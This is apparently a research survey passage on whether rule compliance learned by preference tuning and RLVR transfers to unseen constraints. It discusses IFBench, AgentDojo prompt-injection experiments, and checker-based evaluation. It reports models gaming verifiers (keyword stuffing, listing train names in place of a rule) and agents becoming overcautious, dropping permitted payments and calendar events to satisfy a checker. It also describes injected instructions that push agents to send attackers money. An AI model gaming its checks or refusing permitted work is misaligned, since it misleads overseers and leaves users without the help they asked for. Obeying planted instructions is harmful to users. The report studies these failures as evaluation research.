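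Wei and colleagues show that IFBench scores can rise after training that did not reward constraint compliance. They trained two models with RLVR on maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. IFBench scores rose by 3.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. Neither model had been through ordinary chat training, so both may have had more to gain from any practice at answering. Each result comes from a single training run.

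In the same experiment, Wei and colleagues sampled 32 answers to every prompt and also measured the share of prompts on which at least one answer passed. For the first model, that share fell by 6.7 points on IFBench, even though the average score rose. Training had made the model more consistent on prompts it could already handle, but it now failed every time on some prompts it used to get right occasionally. Evaluators who sample several answers per prompt should report both figures, because a higher average on unseen types can accompany a narrower range of constraints the model can meet.

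The choice of β may also have limited DPO's performance. Pyatkin and colleagues set it to 5, fifty times the common value. Under the standard loss, a difference of 1 between a pair's two log-ratios would then reduce the loss to 0.007, and the pair would have almost no further influence on training. Some versions of DPO divide the log-ratios by the length of the answer, which makes a β of 5 less extreme.

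The chosen and rejected answers also came from five other models. Yamashita and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 16 new answers to each prompt from the model being trained. They preferred one answer to another if it passed every check the other passed and at least one more. DPO on these pairs reached 61.0%, and two versions of GRPO reached 56.4% and 57.1%, averaged over three runs. The test used constraint types included in training, so the result doesn't show whether compliance transfers. But it suggests that DPO did poorly on IFEval in the matched comparison more because of the fixed pairs or the settings than because of the DPO loss.

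The choice of training data can matter more than either. Starting from the same model, GRPO reached 30.6% on IFBench in the matched comparison and 44.6% in the team's final recipe. The two models' IFEval scores, which cover the constraint types used in training, differ by less than three points, so the runs would have looked nearly equal on those types alone.

### Reinforcement learning on five broad types

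*VerIF* reports better transfer from a few constraint types. Its training data contains five kinds of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style). Programs check some of these, and a reasoning model judges the rest. Reinforcement learning on about 22,000 prompts raised the strict IFEval score of Tülu 3's SFT model from 68.4% to 84.5%. Scores rose in most of IFEval's categories, including some outside the five, though gains were larger in the categories that training had covered. Scores did not improve for constraints on how an answer starts and ends, or for constraints on language, where the model already scored 100%.

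How much of this counts as transfer depends on what "type" means. "Format" and "content" are broad enough to cover much of what IFEval tests, so some of the templates that look new may have had close relatives in training. IFBench is a harder test of the same model, and Li and colleagues ran it. They measured 85.0% on IFEval and 23.6% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues had put the starting model at 20.7% on IFBench, so the gain there is about three points, after a gain of around 16 on IFEval. The two groups' scoring may differ, and the true gain could be somewhat larger if the 20.7% is a loose score. (*VerIF* itself mentions a benchmark called IFBench, but that is a different dataset, for testing reward models.)

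*VerIF* provides a more useful result for this question by removing one of the two sources of reward in an experiment. The prompts still contain all the constraints, but the reward covers only some of them, so the rest are unmeasured. This table includes CFBench, a benchmark with a wide range of constraint types.

| Constraints in the reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
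| Program-checked and judged | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judged only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Program-checked only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Rewarding only the judged constraints, such as style, raised the score on IFEval by nearly eight points. A program can check everything in IFEval, so compliance transferred from one kind of constraint to another. It didn't transfer in the other direction, as rewarding only the program-checked constraints lowered the score on CFBench by four points. The second result is the relevant one for a developer whose checkers are all short programs. However, the programs covered less than a quarter of the constraints in this dataset, so that model also had much less to learn from.

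### Preference pairs that depend on the prompt

Li and colleagues report the fullest results of any preference-tuning study on trained and unseen constraint types. They tested both plain pass/fail pairs and their own method, cross-relational preference learning, which also uses 12,000 pairs but builds them differently.

Suppose a prompt asks for at least five bullet points. A strong model, DeepSeek v3.1, rewrites the constraint so that the acceptable answers change in a planned way, for example to "between three and seven bullet points". An answer with nine bullets obeys only the original prompt, one with three obeys only the rewritten prompt, and one with six obeys both. Under each prompt, the two answers that obey it are each preferred to the one that doesn't. Other rewrites make a constraint tighter, looser or incompatible with the original.

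The three-bullet answer is therefore rejected under one prompt and preferred under the other, so a model can learn both preferences only by using the number in the prompt. This addresses the fault Wang and colleagues found in ordinary DPO, which mostly trained the model away from failed answers regardless of what the prompt required.

All the tuned models in the next table were trained with DPO. AutoIF is an earlier method that has a language model write new instructions and checkers from a small set of examples. In the last row, the model being trained wrote the answers itself, generating new ones each round.

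| Training pairs | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, IFBench | Llama, IFEval | Llama, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2 | 26.5 | 80.6 | 22.5 |
| Plain pass/fail | 75.7 | 24.8 | 81.5 | 23.8 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 84.3 | 35.7 |
| Cross-relational | 90.7 | 32.0 | 88.0 | 36.4 |
| Cross-relational, own answers | 76.9 | 33.3 | 85.8 | 27.6 |

The cross-relational pairs beat the plain pairs on IFBench by about 7 points for Qwen and 13 for Llama, so DPO's transfer depends heavily on how the developer builds the pairs. KTO, a preference method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, gave similar results.

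It is less clear why these pairs work better. When a constraint has no number to adjust, the rewriting prompt allows DeepSeek to add a new constraint. "Reply in English" can become "reply in English and use only lowercase letters". Training therefore covers more types than IFEval's 25, and some of the added types may resemble IFBench's. AutoIF's results also suggest that variety alone can help a lot. Its pairs lack the cross-relational design, but both models trained on them score within a point on IFBench of the same models trained with that design, despite scoring much lower on IFEval.

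The gain may also come from DeepSeek's answers. They can't explain the gains in the last row's runs, although DeepSeek still rewrote the constraints and wrote the checkers. Both models gained between five and seven points on both benchmarks in those runs, which is some of the best available evidence that DPO on checker-labelled pairs can help with unseen constraint types. Like the other runs, they had no violation-free control.

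The same comparison included SPAR, a method in which the model learns from corrections to its own failed answers. SPAR raised Qwen's IFBench score from 26.5% to 33.7%, the best result among methods that train on the model's own answers. But it lowered Qwen's score on FollowBench, where a model judges constraints that programs can't check, from 50.9% to 29.6%. A program checks every constraint type in IFBench, so a good result there supports claims only about other program-checkable constraints.

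### How a published test wears out

A set of constraints is held out only from models whose developers didn't train on it. Pyatkin and colleagues published their 58 templates and the checker code, so anyone could generate thousands of new prompts from them. A developer could train on those prompts without using any of the 300 test prompts.

A held-out test set can become less useful even if no one trains on its constraint types. IFBench came with its own training data, which developers use. Li and colleagues trained one version of their models on 2,000 of those prompts. Compared with training on IFEval prompts, this raised Qwen's IFBench score from 32.0% to 34.9% and slightly lowered Llama's. These effects are small, so the training data hasn't made IFBench useless. But IFBench still becomes a weaker test of transfer when teams use its scores to choose their training recipes.

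The main risk in a transfer test is that the starting model's developer already trained it on IFBench's constraint types. The model would then start with a high score, leaving preference tuning less room to improve it. Tuning may also bring back a skill from that earlier training, which the evaluator would mistake for transfer from the new preference pairs.

An evaluator can estimate how much a public benchmark has lost its value as a test of unseen constraints by writing new constraint types and comparing a recent model with an older one on both sets. Suppose a model from early 2025, before IFBench existed, scores 30% on IFBench and 32% on the new types, so the two sets are about equally hard. If a recent model scores 75% on IFBench and 50% on the new types, its lead over the older model is 45 points on IFBench but only 18 on the new types. Most of that 27-point gap probably comes from training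 on the IFBench types or similar ones. IFEval needs the same check, with an older model from before its constraint list became public in 2023.

### Keeping a private reserve

The remedy is to keep a set of constraint types within the team that does the testing. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how one organization built such a set from its own users' requests, which it considered quite unlike the prompts in public benchmarks. A language model extracted constraints from each request and wrote a checker for each one. The organization kept a checker only if it ran, agreed with separate test cases and passed a check against the original constraint. About a third of the requests survived, leaving 1,000 prompts and around 1,800 checkers. Many of the constraints concern structured data, such as which fields a reply must contain and what values they may take.

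This takes less work than writing everything by hand, and it yields constraints that users care about. But the two-thirds of requests that dropped out are probably not a random selection. Constraints that are hard to turn into code will be rare in the reserve, so a person should write some of those separately. The team must also keep the source requests out of the training data, which is easy to forget when both come from the same traffic. Since nobody chose the constraint types in advance, someone has to remove any that match a trained type.

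It helps to divide the reserve in two, so that the team can use one half for important decisions, logging each use, and open the other only for a final claim about transfer. If a recipe does well on the first half and clearly worse on the second, the team has probably been choosing recipes to suit the first. The team should divide the reserve by constraint type, for the same reason as the split between training and test, and should include many types with a few dozen prompts each rather than a handful with hundreds. Four hundred prompts on one type measure compliance with that type precisely, but they count as only one sample for a claim about unseen constraints in general.

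Controlling access to the test templates matters as much as designing the test. The people who build the training pairs shouldn't see the templates, because they may write similar ones without meaning to. If another company hosts the model, it will receive the test prompts, so the team should check whether the contract lets that company train on them. Whenever the developer adds training data, someone should compare the new constraints with the reserved ones again, because the new data may include a type that was previously left out.

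Eventually the team will have to publish some types, or will have used them too often. It can then move them to the routine tests and write replacements. Before the switch, it should run the old and new types on the same two or three models. Otherwise, the team won't know whether a lower score next quarter is due to a worse model or harder constraints.

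## Testing a tool-using agent on rules it was not trained on

IFEval and IFBench test the wording of an answer. An agent that can move money or delete files can also break a rule by acting, so whether compliance transfers to rules about actions needs its own test. Yu ran the most detailed such test that uses preference tuning. Yu used a program compiled from a written policy to check an agent's tool calls, then used the results to label the preference pairs for DPO.

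### The tasks and the checker

The tasks come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does what a user asks with simulated tools such as a bank account or a calendar. Some of the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask what she spent in March, and one of the transactions might include a note telling the agent to send money to a certain account. This attack, known as prompt injection, can succeed if the agent treats the note as an order. Yu used three of the benchmark's suites, which cover banking, travel and workspace tasks (email, calendar and files), and paired each user task with every attack goal in its suite. The agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

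AgentDojo comes without a policy, so Yu wrote a one-page policy for each suite. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the compiler that turned these pages into a checker. A language model proposes rules from the policy's sentences, and ordinary code then repairs or discards proposals that could never work. One such proposal blocked every tool, including the tools that verify identity, until the agent had verified the customer's identity. The finished checker contains no language model. For each tool call, it checks where the information in the call came from. In banking, it refuses a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's history. Text from a file or a transaction never counts as the user's words, so a planted note that says the user approved a payment can't authorize it.

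While collecting training data, Yu let the agent act freely, then replayed the finished runs through the checker to see which calls it would have refused. The main tests worked the same way. A run counts as violating if the checker would have refused at least one of its calls.

### Cutting a run at the forbidden call

Yu set aside 30% of the user tasks in each suite for testing and collected 2,351 runs of the untrained agent on the rest. Yu paired a chosen answer, a run that completed the task without a forbidden call, with a rejected answer, a run on the same task that contained one. Yu cut off each rejected run after the first step with a forbidden call. In the spending example, the agent in the chosen run reads the transactions and reports the total. In the rejected run, it reads the same transactions and sends the attacker money, and the run is cut off there even if the agent went on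 to report the right total.

The cut removes the harmless steps after the violation but not those before it, so it doesn't completely isolate the forbidden call. The method produced 113 pairs, of which 30 came from banking, 57 from travel and 26 from workspace. Before DPO, Yu fine-tuned the agent on 158 runs that completed their tasks without a violation.

### Results on the held-out tasks

In this table, the main model is the one trained on the 113 checker-labelled pairs. All four DPO models started from the fine-tuned model. The figures are percentages of runs under attack with the checker switched off.

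| Model | Violating runs | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| Main model | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |
| Checker-blind control | 20.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
| Violation-free control | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| Rejected answers chosen by attack success | 22.0 | 0.4 | 40.2 |

The test tasks were new to the agent, but the rules were the same ones used to label the pairs, and the attack goals had appeared in training. These results therefore concern measured constraints.

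The gain depended on the rejected answers containing violations. The violation-free control did no better than fine-tuning alone, so preference tuning by itself didn't make the agent more compliant. The checker-blind control, where about half the rejected answers contained violations by accident, scored between the violation-free control and the main model.

The table covers only 23 user tasks, each repeated with 7 to 14 attack goals, so its roughly 240 runs per model contain much less information than 240 separate tasks would. When Yu resampled whole tasks to allow for this, the gap between the main model and the violation-free control was 27 points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 45. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, showed the same pattern. The share of its runs with violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, compared with 28.6% for its violation-free control, but the share of tasks it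 completed also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

Yu also tested whether the position of the cut mattered by cutting the same rejected runs at a random step. In a single training run, this produced a model with violations in 16.9% of its runs, compared with 9.2% for the main model trained with the same seed. The interval for that difference touches zero, so the evidence that the cut's position matters is much weaker than the evidence for the importance of which runs the checker rejects.

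### Equal attack scores, different compliance

For the model in the last row of the table, Yu ignored the policy and used runs in which the attacker reached the goal, which AgentDojo records automatically, as the rejected answers. The model had as many pairs as the main model, spread over the suites in the same way. Attacks succeeded about as rarely, in 0.4% of its runs and 0.5% of the main model's. But 22.0% of its runs broke the policy, more than twice the main model's share. An evaluator who measured only successful attacks would have concluded that the two kinds of label were interchangeable.

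The two measures can differ because an agent can break a rule without completing the attack. It might email a stranger, as the planted text demands, but leave out the detail the attacker wanted. An attack can also succeed without a forbidden call. For example, one of the travel goals requires only that the agent write a certain text in its answer. Of the 63 runs used as rejected answers for this model, 34 (54%) contained a violation, almost the same share as in the checker-blind control. The two models ended up with similar violation rates, so training on labels based on attack success had about the same effect on policy compliance as training on failures picked without looking at the rules.

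Fine-tuning alone had already reduced successful attacks to 5.5%, so the attack score also left little room for a difference. The comparison of violation rates is uncertain because Yu trained the attack-labelled model only once. Resampling the tasks gives an interval of 0.4 to 29 points for the gap between that model and the main one.

### A new attack wording and a suite left out of training

Every attack in training used the same template to introduce the attacker's instructions. When Yu switched to a template the agent had never seen, the untrained agent committed violations in 37.7% of runs, the violation-free control in 33.2%, and the main model in 11.0%. The main model had therefore learned more than to ignore one phrasing. However, the rules and the attacker's goals were the same as in training, so this test doesn't show whether compliance transfers to unmeasured constraints.

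Leaving a whole suite of tasks out of training comes closer to testing an agent on rules it was not trained on. Yu trained a model on only the banking and travel tasks, then tested it on the workspace tasks, which have their own rules. All figures are percentages of workspace runs.

| Training | Violating runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Fine-tuning on banking and travel | 28.8 | 41.7 |
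| Fine-tuning and DPO on banking and travel | 16.7 | 42.9 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on all three suites | 14.1 | 46.0 |

Training on all three suites lowered the violation rate by 20.7 points, and training without the workspace suite lowered it by 18.1. If 20.7 points is the largest reduction attainable, the agent achieved about 87% of it without training on any workspace tasks.

Each row comes from one training run, though, and another of Yu's results suggests that such runs are noisy. After fine-tuning on all three suites, the violation rate on workspace was 34.8%, six points higher than after fine-tuning on banking and travel only. There's no obvious reason why adding workspace would make the agent worse at workspace rules, so the 2.6-point difference between the last two rows means little. Yu also didn't train a violation-free control on banking and travel. The control trained on all three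 suites reached 31.0% on workspace, which suggests that the violations in the rejected answers mattered here too, but the comparison isn't matched.

The workspace rules were also less new than their placement in a separate suite suggests, since three of the four depend on two conditions also used in the travel rules (whether the user named the target of an action, and whether the user asked for a change at all). Breaking the result down by tool shows where the gain occurred. Each figure is the percentage of workspace runs with a forbidden call to that tool.

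| Tool | Used in the training suites | Untrained | Trained on banking and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| create_calendar_event | yes | 22.6 | 8.3 |
| send_email | yes | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| delete_email | no | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| delete_file | no | 3.9 | 8.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on the two tools the agent had encountered in the travel suite. Forbidden uses of delete_file more than doubled, from about 6 runs to about 13. The rule for delete_file has a familiar condition, that the user must have named the file. An agent that had learned the condition itself should have applied it to files too, so this result looks more like learning about particular tools.

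But delete_file may be hard to improve with this recipe. The model trained on all three suites made 5.5 forbidden calls to it per 100 runs, hardly fewer than the untrained agent's 6.5. Since even that model didn't clearly learn the rule, the rise can't establish that transfer failed. The improvement on send_email is also ambiguous. In the held-out workspace tasks, the untrained agent never sent a permitted email while under attack, so an agent that had stopped sending email altogether would get the same score as one that had learned when to send it.

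Unfamiliar settings can also make a trained model refuse more. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection rejected or mishandled harmless prompts on topics absent from their training data. Yu's agent completed more workspace tasks after training than before, so it wasn't refusing tasks in general, although it may still have avoided particular tools.

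The design of the checker weakens the test further. Yu wrote the travel and workspace policies knowing which attacks these suites contain, and the checker's conditions were developed with the same attacks in mind. Workspace was missing from the training data, but the checker already suited it, which wouldn't be true of a rule nobody had foreseen. The study is also a single-author preprint from Corners, the company that developed the checker. The study supports a claim about a few related rules on largely familiar tools, not about written policies in general.

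### When the agent stops acting

Two of the held-out travel tasks require the agent to change something, in both cases by creating a calendar event. The untrained agent completed 9 of the 14 runs on these tasks (64.3%). The main model completed none because it had stopped creating calendar events. Even so, its share of travel runs with violations was zero, down from 45.2%, which is a perfect score on the checker.

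Averaged across the three suites, success on tasks that require a change only went from 21.5% to 21.1%, because an improvement in workspace from 12.9% to 23.7% offset this loss. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Part of that fall is welcome, since the checker also permits payments requested by an attacker if the recipient is already in the account's history.

In the airline experiment mentioned at the start, the DPO-trained agent avoided changing bookings altogether. The experiment used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's policy. The agent still passed 31.7% of its conversations, compared with 21.7% for the untrained agent. It could pass some conversations without changing a booking because, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, some tasks on the benchmark require the agent to refuse. An evaluator who looked only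 at violations and success would have reported an improvement in both.

This was evident from the number of changes per conversation, which fell from 3.20 for the untrained agent to 0.78 after fine-tuning and 0 after DPO. It was also evident from the 40.0% success rate of the fine-tuned model from which DPO had started. According to Yu, DPO discouraged changes of any kind because the rejected airline runs consisted largely of the same kinds of changes that customers needed.

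Other ways of making agents safer have had similar effects. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered a small Qwen model's score on a benchmark of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%. The developers of the data had reported little loss, but they had measured it on easier requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) shifted models' internal activations towards refusal without further training. At the strongest setting that still gave coherent output, this removed 82% to 90% of harmless tool calls in three models.

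*Behavior Beyond Text* separates the number of tool calls from the share of them that are unsafe. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls, 20 of them unsafe, and after training makes 10 calls, 5 of them unsafe. Unsafe calls have fallen by three quarters, but half of all calls are still unsafe, so the agent is no better at choosing which calls to make. But the share is undefined when the agent makes no calls, as in the airline experiment, so an evaluator should report both figures.

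### Permitted and forbidden versions of the same action

Counts of tool calls over whole runs depend on how often each task gives the agent a reason to act. Yu reduced this problem by stopping runs at 41 points where the agent could use the same tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target. For instance, the user might have asked the agent to pay the landlord, while a planted note contained an instruction to pay a stranger. The agent then produced its next step. The table shows how many times each model took each type of action across the 41 situations.

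| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| Main model | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Checker-blind control | 10 | 9 | 22 |
| Violation-free control | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Rejected answers chosen by attack success | 7 | 7 | 27 |

The untrained agent made 23 forbidden calls and the main model made none. The main model also made two more permitted calls than the untrained agent, so it hadn't simply stopped calling tools. But the number of cases in which the agent made neither kind of call rose by 21.

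The agent's behavior differed by tool. All ten permitted calls it made were payments or emails. With those tools, it sometimes acted on the right target and never acted on the wrong one. It never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, even when the rules allowed it. This matches the travel result, where the agent also created no events.

The test covers only one step, so an agent that first checks another file counts as making neither the forbidden nor the permitted call. Also, 13 of the 41 situations begin the same way as rejected runs that the main model had trained on. The smaller Qwen model had no such overlap, and its forbidden calls also fell to zero, from 8 before training, while its permitted calls rose from 6 to 10.

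*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) offers a score for tests of this kind. It pairs a forbidden use with a permitted one that the task requires, and calculates

C = (1 − D) · A

where D is 1 if the forbidden use happens and A is 1 if the permitted use is completed. Otherwise each is 0. An agent that refuses everything has D = 0 but also A = 0, so it scores zero. An agent that allows everything has D = 1 and scores zero as well. Only an agent that tells the two uses apart gets the point.

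Calculating C for each pair and then averaging can give a different result from averaging D and A first. Suppose an agent allows everything in half of the pairs and refuses everything in the other half. It never makes the distinction, so C is zero in every pair and on average. If the evaluator averaged D and A first, both would be 0.5 and the formula would give 0.25.

By this score, Yu's untrained agent gets 8 of 41 and the main model gets 10 of 41. An evaluator who counted only forbidden calls would see them fall from 23 to zero, which would make the improvement look much larger.

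### Replaying the checker before training

The checker causes some of the avoidance. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the checker before any training, then having someone read the refused calls in runs where the agent completed its task, looking for calls the user had asked for. This requires no new runs, since the developer already needs the untrained agent's runs for the training pairs.

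The replay found several such refusals. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the checker refuses because the account number appears only in the bill, not in the user's request. In three workspace tasks, the user doesn't explicitly state an event's title, its participants or a file's identifier. In one of the two travel tasks that need a calendar event, the user asks the agent to "add an event". The checker refuses because it detects requests for changes by looking for twelve words and phrases, such as "schedule" and "update", and "add" isn't among them.

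Of 570 successful training runs, 71 contained a call the checker would refuse, and in 26 of those the user had requested that call. Yu left the rules unchanged, so none of these 26 runs could become a chosen answer. This left no chosen answers with bank payments, because the untrained agent had made successful payments only in the bill task. In the DPO training data, payments therefore appeared only in rejected runs, and the trained agent almost stopped paying people in the held-out tasks.

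The faulty travel rule also distorted the test results. When Yu let the checker block calls during the test, the untrained agent's successes on the two calendar tasks dropped from 9 of 14 runs to 3. Without the block, a run counted as a violation if the agent correctly added the event. So some of the apparent gain in travel compliance came from the agent no longer doing what the user had asked.

Having some legitimate examples of an action isn't always enough to keep a trained agent using it. The untrained agent's compliant runs contained 25 legitimate calendar events, but the trained agent still stopped creating them. Yu then built a more balanced set of pairs, in which each tool had at most twice as many rejected uses as legitimate ones. The share of completed tasks rose to 43.9%, and 11.0% of runs broke a rule, but the agent still solved none of the travel tasks that need a calendar event.

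Yu and colleagues use a broader version of the replay, which calculates how often each pairing of rule and tool would have refused calls in successful runs. In a telecom policy, the compiler had turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. That rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition attached to the tool for reactivating a phone line would have refused none of 44 calls, so the fault lay in one pairing of rule and tool. They flag a pairing if it would have refused at least 90% of its calls in successful runs. This threshold catches rules that are backwards but misses rules that wrongly refuse one request in ten, which can only be found through Yu's task-by-task reading.

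### Other agents trained with a checker

Two other 2026 studies use reinforcement learning to train agents on a checker's verdicts. Neither places an attacker's instructions in what the agent reads.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) wrote rules by hand and penalized each action that broke one. When they trained a theorem-proving model only on penalties for errors, its success rate fell to zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. On an airline benchmark, general rules such as "confirm before calling" similarly led the agent to stop making risky calls within a few rounds of training.

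Li and Shi got a better result on command-line tasks by rewarding success and penalizing destructive commands together. Their agent averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for an agent trained on success alone. It also issued about 13 productive commands, compared with about 4, so avoidance can't explain the lower violation rate. However, both agents completed only around a tenth of the tasks. Yu's training also favored success, since every chosen run had completed its task, but that agent still gave up calendar events. Li and Shi scored their agents on the same rules used in training, so their study is informative about avoidance but doesn't test transfer.

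*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests whether compliance transfers to new rules about the order and number of tool calls, such as calling one tool for each item on a list before combining the results. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 15 rule patterns and tested it on two others. Its compliance score, a weighted share of the rules obeyed, rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on the new patterns and from 0.56 to 0.85 on new examples of the trained ones, a transfer ratio of about 0.6. On the trained patterns with renamed tools, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.77, a ratio of about 0.4.

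The agent was clearly still working on the tasks, since it made nearly as many tool calls on the new patterns as before (5.8 per task, down from 6.3) and its share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. But each left-out set had only 39 tasks, and the tools did only whole-number arithmetic. Half of the reward was for giving the right answer and matching a model solution. An agent that gets better at such exercises will tend to call the tools in the right order, whatever it has learned about following rules. Elkoussy and Perez didn't train a second agent without the compliance reward to measure how much of the gain that explains.

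## Scoring the same outputs with a changed checker

IFEval, IFBench and Yu's agent tests gave models new prompts, constraints or rules, but each used a single checker, so a high score could include false passes. An evaluator can look for these without rerunning the models by scoring the saved outputs against the same constraint with a different checker. Outputs that comply should still pass, while those that passed only because of a weakness in the first checker will fail a second checker without that weakness.

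### A keyword rule with four checkers

The company in the sample plan trains its assistant on "use W at least N times". Suppose a customer asks when the money for a returned kettle will arrive, and the prompt requires the word "refund" at least three times. Three possible answers are:

- A: "Your refund is on its way. We sent the refund on Monday, and a refund takes five working days."
- B: "Refunds take five working days. We refunded you on Monday, but delivery charges are non-refundable."
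- C: "The money will arrive on Friday. Refund refund refund."

The training checker searches for the letters "refund", ignores capitals and counts the matches. The table compares it with three changed versions.

| Checker | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the letters "refund" anywhere (training checker) | pass | pass | pass |
| Counts whole words only | pass | fail | pass |
| Counts whole words, with an unbroken run counting once | pass | fail | fail |
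| Counts sentences that contain the word | fail | fail | fail |

Counting whole words catches B, which never uses the word itself, but C isn't caught until the third checker. The fourth checker is wrong to fail A, which does what the user asked. Whoever wrote that checker wanted to catch keyword stuffing but accidentally added a new constraint, that the word appear in three separate sentences.

The team then runs the training checker and the changed checker on the saved outputs of every model, including the starting model. Suppose the starting model passes the training checker on 60% of prompts and the changed checker on 54%, while the tuned model scores 80% and 60%. The gain from tuning is 20 points on the training checker but only 6 on the changed one. Among outputs that passed the training checker, the share that the changed checker rejects grows from 10% to 25%, which suggests that the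 model learned a shortcut during tuning. If the tuned model had scored 80% and 72%, that share would have stayed at 10%, and the changed checker would just be harder to pass. The team also computes this share for the violation-free control. If it grows just as much there, the shortcut didn't come from contrasting compliant answers with violations.

Ideally the team writes the changed checker before seeing any tuned outputs. If those outputs suggest another shortcut, the team can write a checker for it, but should run that checker on a fresh sample, because a checker written around particular outputs is bound to reject them.

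### Ways to change a checker

The easiest change is an independent reimplementation, in which someone who hasn't seen the training checker's code writes a new checker from the wording of the constraint. This catches programming slips such as counting "non-refundable", but not gaps in the wording, which will probably affect both checkers.

Another option is to make the parsing stricter or looser, as IFEval does with its strict and loose scores. Comparing these scores can't reveal false passes, because the loose checker accepts everything the strict one does. But if a model raised its strict score just by dropping lines like "Sure, here you go", that score would rise much more than the loose one. *VerIF*'s measurements rule this out for Tülu 3, whose strict score rose by 11.3 points and loose score by 11.1 between the SFT model and the finished one. Keyword stuffing, however, would raise both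 scores equally. The loose checker can also accept answers that break a constraint, since removing a ten-word first line brings a 105-word answer under a 100-word limit.

When the output is a program, the evaluator can add test cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR. In one, using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%.

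A different kind of checker can expose shortcuts that no variation on the first one would. If a program did the original checking, a language model can judge whether the same answer obeys the constraint and answers the question. It would probably detect the three words tacked onto the end of answer C. But language models also make errors, often by accepting answers they should reject.

Finally, the evaluator can rename or reorder the inputs. This works only if the output can run on a new input, as a program, a formula or a logical rule can, so it doesn't work for a paragraph about refunds. Renaming an agent's tools, as Elkoussy and Perez did, is a different test because the agent has to act again.

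### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on renaming, called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (two tasks are isomorphic if they have the same structure under different names). The models had to work out why some trains go east and others west. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is the rule "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer by listing that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

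The original checker tests only whether the answer puts each train in the right group, so it accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of trains. The changed checker applies the same answer to a copy of the task in which the trains and cars have new names, such as t1 for train0 and t2 for train1, but the same colors. The rule still works on the copy, but the list fails because it uses the old train names. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed copy.

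Each model gave one answer to each of 1,000 tasks, which were spread across 20 levels of difficulty. The last column of this table shows the percentage of the hardest 250 tasks on which the model's answer also passed after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, easier 500 tasks | Shortcuts, harder 500 tasks | Solved, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44 |
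| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 331 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 to 14 |

The original checker would have ranked the models very differently. On the hardest 250 tasks, GPT-5 Nano solved 3% and took a shortcut on another 74%, so it would have scored about 77% with the original checker, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.

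More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks. Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model writes before answering. GPT-5 Mini took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. But the share of the hardest tasks it solved with a genuine rule also rose, from 8% to 44%.

Some shortcuts were disguised as rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several cars, which it listed by name. A stricter parser that bans plain lists would have accepted this answer, but renaming the cars exposes it as a shortcut.

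Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR. None of the eight models trained without it took any, although they failed most of the hardest tasks and shortcuts could have helped them just as much. But the comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues presume which of them went through RLVR. Two OLMo models that were certainly trained with RLVR took no shortcuts, and nearly three quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 Nano. A closer comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, which took no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training but more RLVR and took 13.

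A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO with RLVR for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. In the run with the original checker, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the renaming checker's levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per checker, on one type of puzzle.

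### From RLVR to DPO

Extending this result to preference tuning is an inference. The starting model in the controlled experiment had already been through DPO and showed no gap at first, but this is weak evidence against it because the model's DPO pairs were not built with the train checker.

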